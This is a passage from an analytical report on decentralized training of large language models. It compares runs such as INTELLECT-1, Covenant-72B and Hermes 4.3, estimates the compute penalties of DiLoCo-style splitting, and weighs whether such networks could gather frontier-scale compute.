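The data probably caused much of the poor MMLU result, and the high learning rate, the optimizer or both probably caused the general weakness. Nous Research doesn't name a cause, but its later experiments with data mixtures suggest that it considered the data worth fixing first. Finishing the saved checkpoint's training with a falling learning rate would take relatively little compute and help narrow down the cause. If the HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores stayed low, the optimizer would become the most likely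 cause of the general weakness.

### INTELLECT-2 and its starting point

For INTELLECT-2, the relevant comparison is with QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Jaghouar and colleagues tested both on mathematics, programming, science and instruction following:

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.8% | 76.6% | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.9% | 64.8% | +0.1 |
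| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8% | 66.1% | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.8% | 66.3% | +0.5 |
| IFEval | 81.5% | 83.4% | −1.9 |

Jaghouar and colleagues don't give margins of error, but the number of questions allows a rough estimate. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than INTELLECT-2's largest gain. For a single attempt at 30 problems, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) would be:

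√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 30) ≈ 7.6 points

The published scores aren't multiples of 3.3, so they must be averages over several attempts. With ten attempts per problem, random variation in the answers would add at most about 2.4 points of error to each score and 3.4 to the difference between two models. A 2.2-point lead is within that range. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, INTELLECT-2's lead equals one question.

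The drop on IFEval is about ten of 541 prompts, which could also be chance. But INTELLECT-2 was trained only on math and programming problems, so one would expect small gains there and a small loss in following other instructions. The prompts differed too, since only INTELLECT-2's included an instruction to think for 10,000 tokens.

INTELLECT-2's rewards on its training problems rose clearly, so the training worked, but little of that improvement carried over to the benchmarks. Its high scores therefore come mostly from the Alibaba model it started from. Similarly, much of Hermes 4.3's performance comes from ByteDance's base model. Nous Research reports that Hermes 4.3 nearly matches the company's earlier 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4.

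### The newest models

The largest decentralized model so far has no useful scores. *Orion-100B* (Cruz, 2026) describes a 100-billion-parameter model that the company Macrocosmos trained on 48 GPUs in five American data centers. Training stopped because of the cost after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B used. The aim was to test the system, not to produce a finished model.

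A newer model has higher reported scores than Covenant-72B, but its developers avoided the problem of joint training. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition from June to August 2026 on the part of Bittensor that had hosted Covenant-72B. Each participant took the best version so far, trained it further on their own hardware with any data they liked, and submitted the result. A submission replaced that version if it predicted a common sample of text better by a statistically reliable margin. Of 2,163 submissions tested, 203 succeeded.

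Participants only had to exchange finished models, so slow connections mattered little. But the work of the other 90% never entered the model, and one participant's hardware limited the size of each improvement.

The final model has 8.6 billion parameters and reportedly scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B. It also solved 39.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 20.8%. These scores are hard to interpret because dendriteholdings doesn't say how many examples the prompts included or which datasets it trained on. It also hasn't documented any check for benchmark questions in the training text. If the scores are right, better data and methods made up for the model being eight times smaller.

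Both models are still far behind current open models (those whose weights anyone can download). Covenant-72B, whose report appeared in March 2026, performs roughly like Llama 2 70B, which Meta released more than two and a half years earlier, in July 2023. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model five points behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's index on September 1, 2026, compared with an average gap of eight points, or about four months.

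The tests also differ. Mozilla compares open and closed models on tasks that take people hours, while developers still judge Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I mainly by multiple-choice questions and short math problems. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from January 2025, scored 78.6% on AIME 2024 in the INTELLECT-2 tests. Teutonic-I has had no training in extended reasoning, so it would need substantial post-training before it could be compared fairly with such models.

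## Measuring what the splitting itself costs

Comparisons with other developers' models mix the effect of decentralized training with the effects of data and training recipe. To separate these effects, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same text with the same compute, once exchanging gradients at every step and once with the decentralized method. Any difference between the two results too large to be chance would then come from the method.

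INTELLECT-1 had no matching run without the splitting. Its high compute utilization can't substitute for that comparison, because a GPU can be busy and still contribute little to training. For example, if two nodes spend 100 steps moving a weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, both run at full speed, but their changes average to zero.

Training a centralized twin for comparison roughly doubles the cost of a run. For Covenant-72B, Sarfi and colleagues say an exact centralized comparison was not practical. Pluralis-8B's reference run was a partial twin, but it stopped early and used the same compression as the public run. The best evidence therefore comes from controlled experiments on smaller models.

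### Which centralized run to compare with

In the original experiment, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, better than the 15.30 of a centralized run that used the same compute with batches eight times the normal size. Douillard and colleagues also tried centralized training with the normal batch size and eight times as many steps. This used the same compute and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. They conclude that DiLoCo gives up some compute and data efficiency to save time, because merging the work of eight workers has much the same effect as using too large a batch.

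Adding more workers soon brought little improvement. Going from eight workers to 64, with each taking the same number of steps, used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A centralized run might also have gained little from such large batches, but the experiment included no centralized run of that size for comparison.

These runs started from a model that had already completed 24,000 ordinary steps. In OpenDiLoCo, Jaghouar and colleagues repeated the experiment from scratch and got 13.73 with DiLoCo and 13.68 with large-batch data parallelism. DiLoCo was behind for most of the run. It was still significantly worse at 44,000 steps and caught up only at the end, after 88,000.

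Their larger experiment, with 1.1 billion parameters and four workers, makes it possible to express the loss of quality as compute. The centralized run reached a perplexity of 10.52, and another with a quarter of the compute reached 11.85. DiLoCo with 125 inner steps reached 10.76, which lies 19% of the way from the better result to the worse one on a logarithmic scale. This gives:

compute penalty ≈ 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

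A compute penalty of 1.3 means DiLoCo needed 1.3 times the compute a centralized run would have needed to do equally well. With 500 inner steps, the penalty was about 1.9.

The learning curves suggest a lower penalty for the 125-step run, about 1.2, based on when the centralized run first reached 10.76. This is probably an underestimate, because a centralized run planned to be shorter would have lowered its learning rate earlier and reached 10.76 sooner.

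### How the penalty changes with model size

The most thorough study, from Google, is *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with data parallelism and with DiLoCo using one, two, four and eight workers. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the DiLoCo workers merged every 30 steps. They searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method separately, which avoids giving the centralized run an unsuitable batch size. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

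The table shows how much higher DiLoCo's loss was than that of data parallelism:

| Parameters | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers | Compute penalty, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5 |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |

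The last column follows from the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted to their centralized runs, in which loss is proportional to parameters^−0.0953. Since the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and therefore:

compute penalty ≈ (DiLoCo loss ÷ centralized loss)^21

Making up for a 1% higher loss thus takes about 23% more compute, so gaps that look negligible in a table of losses can take a lot of compute to close.

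The penalty was clearly smaller for larger models, but the trend doesn't guarantee that it will disappear. Based on the separate trends for each number of workers, DiLoCo should match data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters with four workers and at about 10 billion with eight. But with four workers, DiLoCo's loss was still 0.006 higher at both 4 and 10 billion, the same gap as at 2.4 billion. The study didn't include a test of eight workers at 10 billion parameters.

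The improvement in the two-worker column comes from DiLoCo's outer optimizer rather than from splitting. DiLoCo with a single worker, which involves no splitting, beat data parallelism at every size, and at 10 billion parameters one worker and two workers reached the same loss, 2.086. A centralized developer could use the outer optimizer too. Compared with one DiLoCo worker instead of ordinary data parallelism, eight workers had a penalty of about 1.5 at 550 million parameters and 1.4 at 2.4 billion.

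Later work at Google supports the finding that eight workers do little harm to larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which workers never wait for each other. The researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens with eight workers and with ordinary data parallelism. The eight-worker model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the data-parallel model. But benchmarks may be too coarse to reveal a small penalty, since the data-parallel averages moved by up to 0.4 points on text and 0.7 on images when the researchers repeated that run with simulated hardware failures.

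The evidence on longer rounds is less consistent. Charles and colleagues tested rounds of up to 300 steps and found that longer rounds harmed larger models less. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that rounds of 1,000 steps had little effect on a model of 160 million parameters and noticeably harmed models of 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model also trained on a different dataset, though, so size may not be the reason.

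For INTELLECT-1, with up to 14 nodes and rounds of 100 steps, a penalty of around 1.5 seems plausible. Among Meta's first Llama models, the 13B used nearly twice the compute of the 7B and scored about 3 points higher on HellaSwag. A penalty of 1.5 would therefore lower the HellaSwag score by roughly 2 points, which is only part of INTELLECT-1's shortfall of about 7 points against the Llama models. On MMLU, the two Llama models were 12 points apart, so the same penalty could account for INTELLECT-1's entire shortfall of 4 points.

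### The sixfold extrapolation to 10,000 nodes

A network of home computers would need far more than eight nodes. Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. If every further factor of eight costs the same again, the penalty at 10,000 nodes is:

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) = 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which loss is proportional to parameters^−0.0985 × workers^0.0116. It gives a penalty of 1.6 for eight workers and almost 9 for 10,000. Both estimates assume that every eightfold increase in workers multiplies the penalty by the same factor, so a small difference between them at eight workers becomes much larger at 10,000. That assumption is a weakness of both. The formula was also the least accurate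 of four at predicting the losses of the 2.4-billion-parameter models, which the researchers had held back as a test.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (July 2026) tests the assumption more directly. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues trained 178-million-parameter models with up to 128 workers and 512-million-parameter models with up to 64, keeping total compute the same for each model size. Workers merged every 30 steps.

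Their centralized runs provide a scale for converting loss into compute. The 512-million-parameter model used 8.3 times as much compute as the 178-million-parameter one and reached a loss of 2.633 instead of 2.881. With 64 DiLoCo workers, the larger model reached only 2.863, barely better than the small centralized one. Splitting the work had wasted most of the additional compute. The table gives the penalties for the larger model, along with those for IsoLoCo, an improved method from the same study:

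| Workers | If each factor of eight cost 1.5 | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

At eight workers, DiLoCo matches Epoch AI's figure. Going from eight to 64 multiplies the penalty by a further 4.9, so the penalty at 64 workers exceeds the estimate for 10,000. Sarfi and colleagues found a similarly steep rise. With 50 inner steps and 512 million parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 2.81 with eight workers and 2.93 with 32, compared with 2.69 for the centralized run. On the scale from Horoi and colleagues, these are penalties of roughly 3 and 7.

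Theory gives a reason to expect some increase. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows that, in a simplified form of DiLoCo, several workers produce noisier updates than one at the same total batch size.

The fixed batch size may also exaggerate the problem. Horoi and colleagues divided the same total batch among all workers, so each of the 64 processed only about 32,000 tokens per step, while an INTELLECT-1 node processed over a million. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size rises with the number of workers, so a developer with 64 nodes would probably use larger batches. But the total batch can't keep growing with the number of nodes. If 10,000 nodes each processed a million tokens per step, each step would use 10 billion tokens, and a run on 1 trillion tokens would have only 100 steps.

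The penalties measured in small models may also not apply to larger ones. In the test by Sarfi and colleagues with 2 billion parameters and 16 workers, DiLoCo's loss corresponds to a penalty of about 1.3, well below the penalties at 512 million parameters. The steep rise may therefore begin at higher worker counts in larger models, but no controlled study has tested dozens of workers on a model of 10 billion parameters or more.

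Better merging can also reduce the penalty. The average pseudo-gradient for each weight matrix can be broken down into independent directions of change, each with its own strength. In DiLoCo, a few directions dominate. IsoLoCo sets all the strengths to their mean before the outer step, and most of the gain comes from weakening the strongest directions. With 64 workers, this cut the penalty from 7.1 to 2.1. The values at or below 1 again partly reflect a better outer optimizer, because IsoLoCo with one worker also beat ordinary data parallelism. Compared with that single worker, the penalty at 64 workers is about 3. Horoi and colleagues have not yet tested IsoLoCo with heavily compressed updates, which a run over slow connections would probably need.

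The sixfold figure is therefore poorly supported, and the penalty could be higher or lower. With plain DiLoCo and small models, the penalty at 10,000 nodes would almost certainly be much higher. If each eightfold increase in workers beyond 64 multiplied the penalty by another 4.9, it would exceed 300-fold, although this extrapolation is no more reliable than Epoch AI's. Large models and better merging could reduce the penalty, but nobody knows by how much.

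This penalty depends on the number of model copies that train separately, not the number of machines. Machines with fast enough links, or those that share one copy as in Pluralis-8B, can count as a single worker. Developers can therefore add hardware without adding workers, as long as the machines within each group can communicate quickly enough.

### Hermes 4.3, trained twice

None of these studies covers Psyche's approach of sending small updates at every step. Besides DeMo's own tests, Sarfi and colleagues compared DeMo with other methods, including a competing one of their own. With 512 million parameters and eight workers, DeMo reached a loss of 2.83 at best, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for AdamW with full gradients. This is a penalty of about 3 on the same scale as before. Sarfi and colleagues may have tuned DeMo less carefully than their own method, but the result is a reason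 not to assume that compression at every step leaves the loss unchanged.

Nous Research has done the most realistic comparison, and its result was much more favorable. The company post-trained Hermes 4.3 twice from the same 36-billion-parameter base model. It trained one version centrally with AdamW and the other with its DisTrO optimizer on 24 Psyche nodes, which were spread across several data centers and connected over the open internet.

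The Psyche run was stable and processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second, or 6,000 per node. Nous Research reports that the nodes exchanged all their updates while computing, so communication added no waiting time. It also reports that throughput was effectively the same as in centralized training. The Psyche version scored higher than the centralized one on a set of benchmarks. Nous Research says earlier runs gave similar results, and it released the centralized version so others could compare the two.

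This makes it unlikely that the Psyche method seriously damages a model during post-training, but it doesn't show that decentralized training produces better models. Two runs with the same method can differ by chance, and a single pair gives no estimate of how much. The optimizer also differed. If DisTrO suited this task better than AdamW, that advantage wouldn't depend on where the machines were, because a centralized run could have used DisTrO too. A third run, with DisTrO and uncompressed updates in one data center, would help separate the effects.

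Fine-tuning is also easier to split than pretraining. The base model already has most of its abilities, so even a somewhat inefficient method starts from a high level. The weights need to change relatively little, and models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually remain similar enough to average, as Horoi and colleagues explain. Pretraining starts from random weights, and in OpenDiLoCo, DiLoCo fell furthest behind early in training from scratch. The Hermes result is therefore good evidence that the method works for post-training large models on Psyche, but weak evidence about whether it harmed Consilience.

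### Combining lost time and lost learning

A decentralized run can lose time while its nodes communicate, and it can learn less from the computing it does. Multiplying the two losses gives the total cost in GPU time relative to a centralized run of the same quality:

cost multiplier = (total time ÷ computing time) × compute penalty

A small example is a run on eight nodes with INTELLECT-1's step time of 22.8 seconds and its median global exchange of 469 seconds. For rounds of 30 steps, the 2.4-billion-parameter result gives a compute penalty of 1.25, and longer rounds raise it. In tests by Horoi and colleagues with eight workers and 178 million parameters, going from 30 to 120 steps increased DiLoCo's loss from 2.950 to 2.976, so the penalty at 100 steps would be about 1.5.

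| Eight nodes | 30 steps per round | 100 steps per round |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per round | 684 seconds | 2,280 seconds |
| Exchange per round | 469 seconds | 469 seconds |
| Total time ÷ computing time | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Compute penalty | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Cost multiplier | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The longer rounds have a slightly lower multiplier, which supports Prime Intellect's choice of 100 steps for slow global links. Within the United States, where the median exchange took 103 seconds, the multipliers would be about 1.4 for the shorter rounds and 1.5 for the longer ones, so shorter rounds would have been at least as good.

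Overlapping the exchange with computing would remove most of the lost time, but it can increase the compute penalty. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, explain that the simplest way to do this applies each merged update one round late, which slows learning. Their method avoids late updates and, in tests with up to 16 workers and 500 million parameters, reached a lower loss than earlier methods that overlap the whole exchange with computing.

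None of these multipliers includes stoppages, which apparently limited INTELLECT-1 to 25 days of computing in 42 days. If the eight-node run lost as much time, the multiplier for 100-step rounds would rise from 1.8 to about 2.5, or slightly less after allowing for stoppages in a centralized run.

For 10,000 nodes, Epoch AI's penalty of 6 and the same time factor of 1.2 give a multiplier of about 7. Both inputs are optimistic. The penalty assumes that each eightfold increase in nodes reduces efficiency by no larger a factor than the first, and the time factor leaves out delays that grow with the network. In a ring of 10,000 nodes, data makes about 20,000 consecutive hops. At 50 milliseconds per hop, this alone would add 17 minutes to each exchange, so developers would have to arrange the nodes differently. Even with a multiplier of 7, the 10,000 nodes would achieve only as much as about 1,400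 of the same machines in one data center.

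## Judging whether such training could reach frontier scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training at the scale of the most capable models was technically feasible over the internet, but that developers of decentralized runs would probably not gather enough compute for it this decade. Internet connections would have to carry the updates of a much larger model, participants' machines would have to hold that model, and enough owners would have to contribute hardware. Because frontier training runs keep getting larger, decentralized networks would also have to grow faster than centralized ones to catch up.

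A useful target is 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than this. A decentralized run would need more compute than a centralized one to train an equally good model, because splitting the work among many nodes makes training less efficient.

### What stronger compression would allow

Epoch AI starts from INTELLECT-1, whose nodes synchronized every 100 steps and sent 8-bit values. Sending 4-bit values would halve the data, and sending only a quarter of the values would cut it by another factor of four. A model eight times larger could then exchange its updates in the same time. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the model, so compute grows with the square of model size:

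8² × 6 × 10²² ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out the data a receiving node needs to identify which quarter of the values was sent. A simple way to mark their positions takes one bit per parameter, which raises the average from 1 bit per parameter to 2 and reduces the saving from eightfold to fourfold.

Covenant-72B tests the argument in practice. It has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, and its nodes compressed their messages much more than Epoch AI's example assumes. Compared with INTELLECT-1's method, uploads fell about 70-fold but downloads only about fourfold.

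Epoch AI's claim about model size has therefore held up fairly well. But Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on about the same amount of text as INTELLECT-1, so it used only eight times the compute, compared with about 50 times under the square rule. Compression makes a larger model possible, but training it fully still requires more hardware.

### Streaming DiLoCo

Epoch AI expects a further gain from hiding the exchanges behind computation. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, changed DiLoCo in three ways:

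1. **Fragments:** The nodes divide the model's layers into fragments and synchronize one at a time. With two fragments and 100-step rounds, they exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total data stays the same, but the peaks are half as high.
2. **Overlap:** Nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged update arrives, each node applies the outer optimizer and blends the result with its own current weights:
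 new weights = α × own weights + (1 − α) × merged weights
 With α = 1, a node would ignore the others. With α = 0, it would discard whatever it had learned in that fragment during the exchange.
3. **4-bit values:** Each value has one bit for its sign and three for its rough size. Nodes still add the values up at 32 bits.

In a simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep nodes computing 95% of the time. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The required bandwidth hardly rises with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for exchanging data.

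These results are encouraging for data centers with good internet connections, but a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second is still 17 to 80 times too slow. Douillard and colleagues also trained real models of up to 4 billion parameters, but with only two copies of each, so their tests provide little evidence about networks with many nodes.

### Why the gains don't multiply

INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 7. If the exchange ran in the background, it could take five times as long without delaying anything, which seems to allow a model five times larger. Epoch AI points out in a note that this is too optimistic. To train a larger model in the same number of days, the network has to be faster, and a faster network finishes its 100 steps sooner. For a model n times larger:

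- The work in each round grows by n (model size) × n^0.3 (batch size), while the network's speed has to grow by n². Computing time therefore changes by n^1.3 ÷ n² = n^−0.7.
- Exchange time grows by n.

The exchange takes as long as the computing when 38 × n^−0.7 = 7 × n, which gives n ≈ 2.7. The article's main text uses a more cautious factor of 2, perhaps because no real schedule hides every exchange perfectly. The difference matters because a factor of 2 means 4 times the compute, while 2.7 means 7 times.

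The larger problem is combining this gain with the one from compression. Multiplying Epoch AI's factors of 8 and 2 would give a model 16 times larger and 256 times the compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the rule in the note applies to the first factor as well. With a model eight times larger, 100 steps would take only 9 minutes, so a 7-minute exchange would leave little time to spare. If compression reduces the data per parameter by a factor c, the rule becomes:

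n = (38 × c ÷ 7)^(1 ÷ 1.7)

| Data per parameter, compared with INTELLECT-1 | Largest model | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 27 billion parameters | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| A quarter | 61 billion | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| An eighth | 92 billion | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| A hundredth | 410 billion | 10²⁶ FLOP |

These figures assume the same links and 42-day run as INTELLECT-1. With an eighth of the data, the result is a third of what multiplying the factors suggests. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take a hundredfold reduction. Longer rounds could provide part of that, with some loss of quality, and a longer run would relax the requirement because a slower network leaves more time between exchanges. So the reduction might be possible, but no public run has come close to it for downloads.

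The calculation also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes one that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Nodes holding whole copies of this model would exchange updates for all 535 billion parameters but do only as much computing as for a 23-billion-parameter model. Relative to the computing, the exchange would be about 23 times larger than for a dense model. Some researchers have put different experts on different nodes to avoid this, but none of the five main public runs did.

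### Fitting the model into the machines

INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B all required each node to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradient and AdamW's averages, the memory requirement rises quickly:

| Model | Memory for one copy | Hardware for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) | 160 GB | One server with eight H100s (640 GB) |
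| Consilience (40 billion) | 640 GB | One server with eight data-center GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | 1,160 GB | One server with eight B200s (about 1,440 GB) |
| A 410-billion-parameter model | 6,600 GB | Five servers with eight B200s each |

DiLoCo's outer optimizer stores two extra numbers per parameter. Streaming DiLoCo can keep these in ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time, so they add only about 2% to the GPU memory needed for a 100-billion-parameter model. Even so, each participant at frontier scale would need several of the best available servers with fast links between them, in effect a small data center. Storing numbers with fewer bits would help, but not enough for someone with a single GPU to take part.

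Splitting the model, as Pluralis Research did for Pluralis-8B and for an earlier model with 7.5 billion parameters, removes this requirement. Avraham and colleagues argue that it also gets easier as models grow. For a stage with a given number of layers, the computing grows with the square of the model's width (the number of values that represent each token), while the data sent to the next stage grows only in proportion to the width:

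computing ÷ data sent ∝ layers per stage × width × compression

Doubling a model's width therefore halves the bandwidth needed per unit of computation. Avraham and colleagues' compression also improved with model size. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed 40 numbers to represent each token's 2,048, while Pluralis-8B needed about 51 to represent each token's 5,120. They don't claim a general law from these two models.

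GPU memory limits how many layers fit in a stage. Long (2024) notes in *Decentralized Training Looms*, Pluralis Research's optimistic case for such training, that one layer of Llama 3 70B takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits per number. That is enough to run the model, but training takes about eight times as much, or 16 GB, unless the software moves some of the data to ordinary memory, as Pluralis Research's did. With one layer per gaming card, the model's 80 layers would become 80 stages, compared with seven in Pluralis-8B. Every text would make 160 round trips between trainers and workers, and keeping the GPUs busy would take many more trainers.

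More trainers and workers also strain the shared directory that the machines use to find each other. In the Pluralis-8B run, after outsiders joined, lookups at first took nine to ten times longer. Adding copies of each stage instead would make the copies drift further apart. The bandwidth argument for splitting is convincing, but coordination at this scale is untested.

### The argument from latency

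Sceptics also point to network delay. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, considers frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Every connection adds a fixed delay, and light in a fiber travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a formula for when such delays become a hard limit. It applies when several machines share each layer and have to communicate after every matrix multiplication:

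largest model = training time × batch size ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

For three months of training with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, as inside a data center, the limit on model size is about 400 trillion parameters. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, typical of a long internet connection, the limit falls to about 65 billion, no matter how many machines take part. Larger batches raise the limit in proportion. The formula counts only the delays, not the time to send the data.

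This is a good reason not to split single layers across the internet, and none of the public runs did so. INTELLECT-1's nodes waited for each other once every 38 minutes, so a delay of 50 milliseconds per message mattered little. Pluralis-8B's workers communicated far more often, but only between stages, and they hid most of the delay by processing other texts while they waited. Erdil's objection is therefore much stronger against ordinary training methods than against the ones these developers used.

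Later research has reduced the traffic further. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) divided texts of 132,000 tokens among eight GPUs. Without compression, training over links of 300 megabits per second was more than 20 times slower than in a cluster. Compression made it almost as fast, though the model had only 800 million parameters. *SPICE* (2026) found that nodes learn more when they exchange fewer values with more partners, and that this limits the loss of quality as the number of model copies grows. Epoch AI's technical optimism therefore seems reasonable, although its figures are too generous.

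### Where the compute would come from

Epoch AI generously estimates that Covenant AI's network, the largest, performs 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of a large data center's 3 × 10²⁰. Pluralis-8B averaged only 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, based on the 3.08 × 10²² FLOP that Avraham and colleagues measured over 40 days.

Pluralis Research could have had more participants. It limited the run to about 60 outside nodes at a time and reached that limit within two days. Over the whole run, it received requests to join from 612 different internet addresses and admitted 208, typically after hours of waiting. But the unmet demand was small compared with what a frontier run needs. Contributors' nodes had a peak speed of very roughly 300 trillion FLOP per second each. If all 612 applicants had brought one such node, and the network had used them as efficiently as the actual run did, it would have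 reached about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, still around 7,000 times slower than the large data center.

For an idea of how far volunteers could go, Epoch AI looks at Folding@home, which simulates proteins on computers that people lend for free. At its peak in 2020 it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate is generous because the peak came early in the COVID-19 pandemic and didn't last. Long gives a figure half as high, with normal capacity much lower. Folding@home's computers also work on separate tasks, so they don't need to exchange updates. If splitting up the training cut its effective compute by a factor of six, Epoch AI's rough figure for 10,000 nodes, the run would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data center. Alibaba used roughly that much for Qwen 2.5 32B in 2024.

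Bitcoin is the optimists' best precedent because it shows how much hardware a network can gather by paying contributors. Long estimates that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. A network with no central owner had thus assembled hardware that used about 70 times as much power as Meta's planned H100s would.

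However, power is a misleading measure here because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI instead values Bitcoin's equipment at $30 billion, based on about 943 units of mining speed at $30 million each. At the efficiency assumed in that cost, the network would draw about 14 gigawatts, while the same money would buy an AI data center of only about one gigawatt. That data center could still do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than enough for a frontier run.

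But the comparison is only about money. Mining machines can't train models, so someone would have to spend the $30 billion again. Mining also needs almost no communication, and anyone can check a miner's result almost instantly, whereas checking a training update takes a system like Gauntlet.

A third possibility is to use AI chips that already exist. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide. One of the largest data centers had 300,000 of them, or about 2%. A network with the sixfold loss would need about 11% of the world's supply to match that data center. Some of these chips may well be idle at times, but according to Transformer, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say only around a dozen companies own data centers that could deliver enough compute for frontier models. Those companies have little reason to lend their chips to a competitor.

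### What would pay contributors

An H100 running at INTELLECT-1's global utilization of 36% would take roughly 78 million hours to do 10²⁶ FLOP. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, that would cost about $160 million, before any loss from splitting the run. Sacra's *Prime Intellect*, a company profile, puts Prime Intellect's total funding at a little over $150 million.

Some contributors may accept less than the full market price. Long argues that home computers need no separate cooling, that small sites can use cheap power such as landfill gas, and that people can lend machines they already bought for other purposes. This is plausible for gaming cards but less so for the servers that Covenant-72B required, since their owners could rent them out elsewhere.

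Long's stronger argument is that cost is secondary, because if users flock to the best model, whoever assembles the most compute can earn back a high training cost. But contributors have to be paid well before the model is the best. Long suggests that a network could start with smaller useful products, such as fine-tuned versions of open models, and grow from there. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) supports the technical part of this plan. It adapted existing models over slow links without losing quality, and compression made training more than 40 times faster. It remains unclear whether customers would pay enough for such models.

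The developers have proposed different ways to share the income. Covenant AI paid participants in Bittensor's cryptocurrency, so their income depended on the token's price. Prime Intellect has proposed giving contributors ownership stakes in models. Pluralis Research wants to keep the weights divided among participants, so that nobody can copy the model and the network can charge for its use. This would give contributors something to sell, but it conflicts with releasing the weights for anyone to download, which is one of the main reasons many people support decentralized training.

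### Could decentralized training catch up?

Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralized projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while frontier training grew about fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

For a 1,000-fold gap, this gives 5 years, slightly less than the 5.5 that Epoch AI reports. The growth rate also depends on the dates used. A 600,000-fold increase over five full years is only about 14-fold per year.

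| Gap in compute | Growing 20-fold per year | Growing 14-fold per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200-fold (Covenant-72B to 10²⁶ FLOP) | 3.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 1,000-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5.0 years | 6.7 years |
| 3,000-fold (a guess for the largest planned model) | 5.8 years | 7.8 years |

A much larger gap adds only a few years, so the result depends mostly on whether growth continues at the same pace. Recent runs suggest it has slowed. From INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to the Covenant-72B report in March 2026, the record rose eightfold in 16 months, or about fivefold per year. The frontier is growing at least that fast, so at this rate decentralized training would never catch up.

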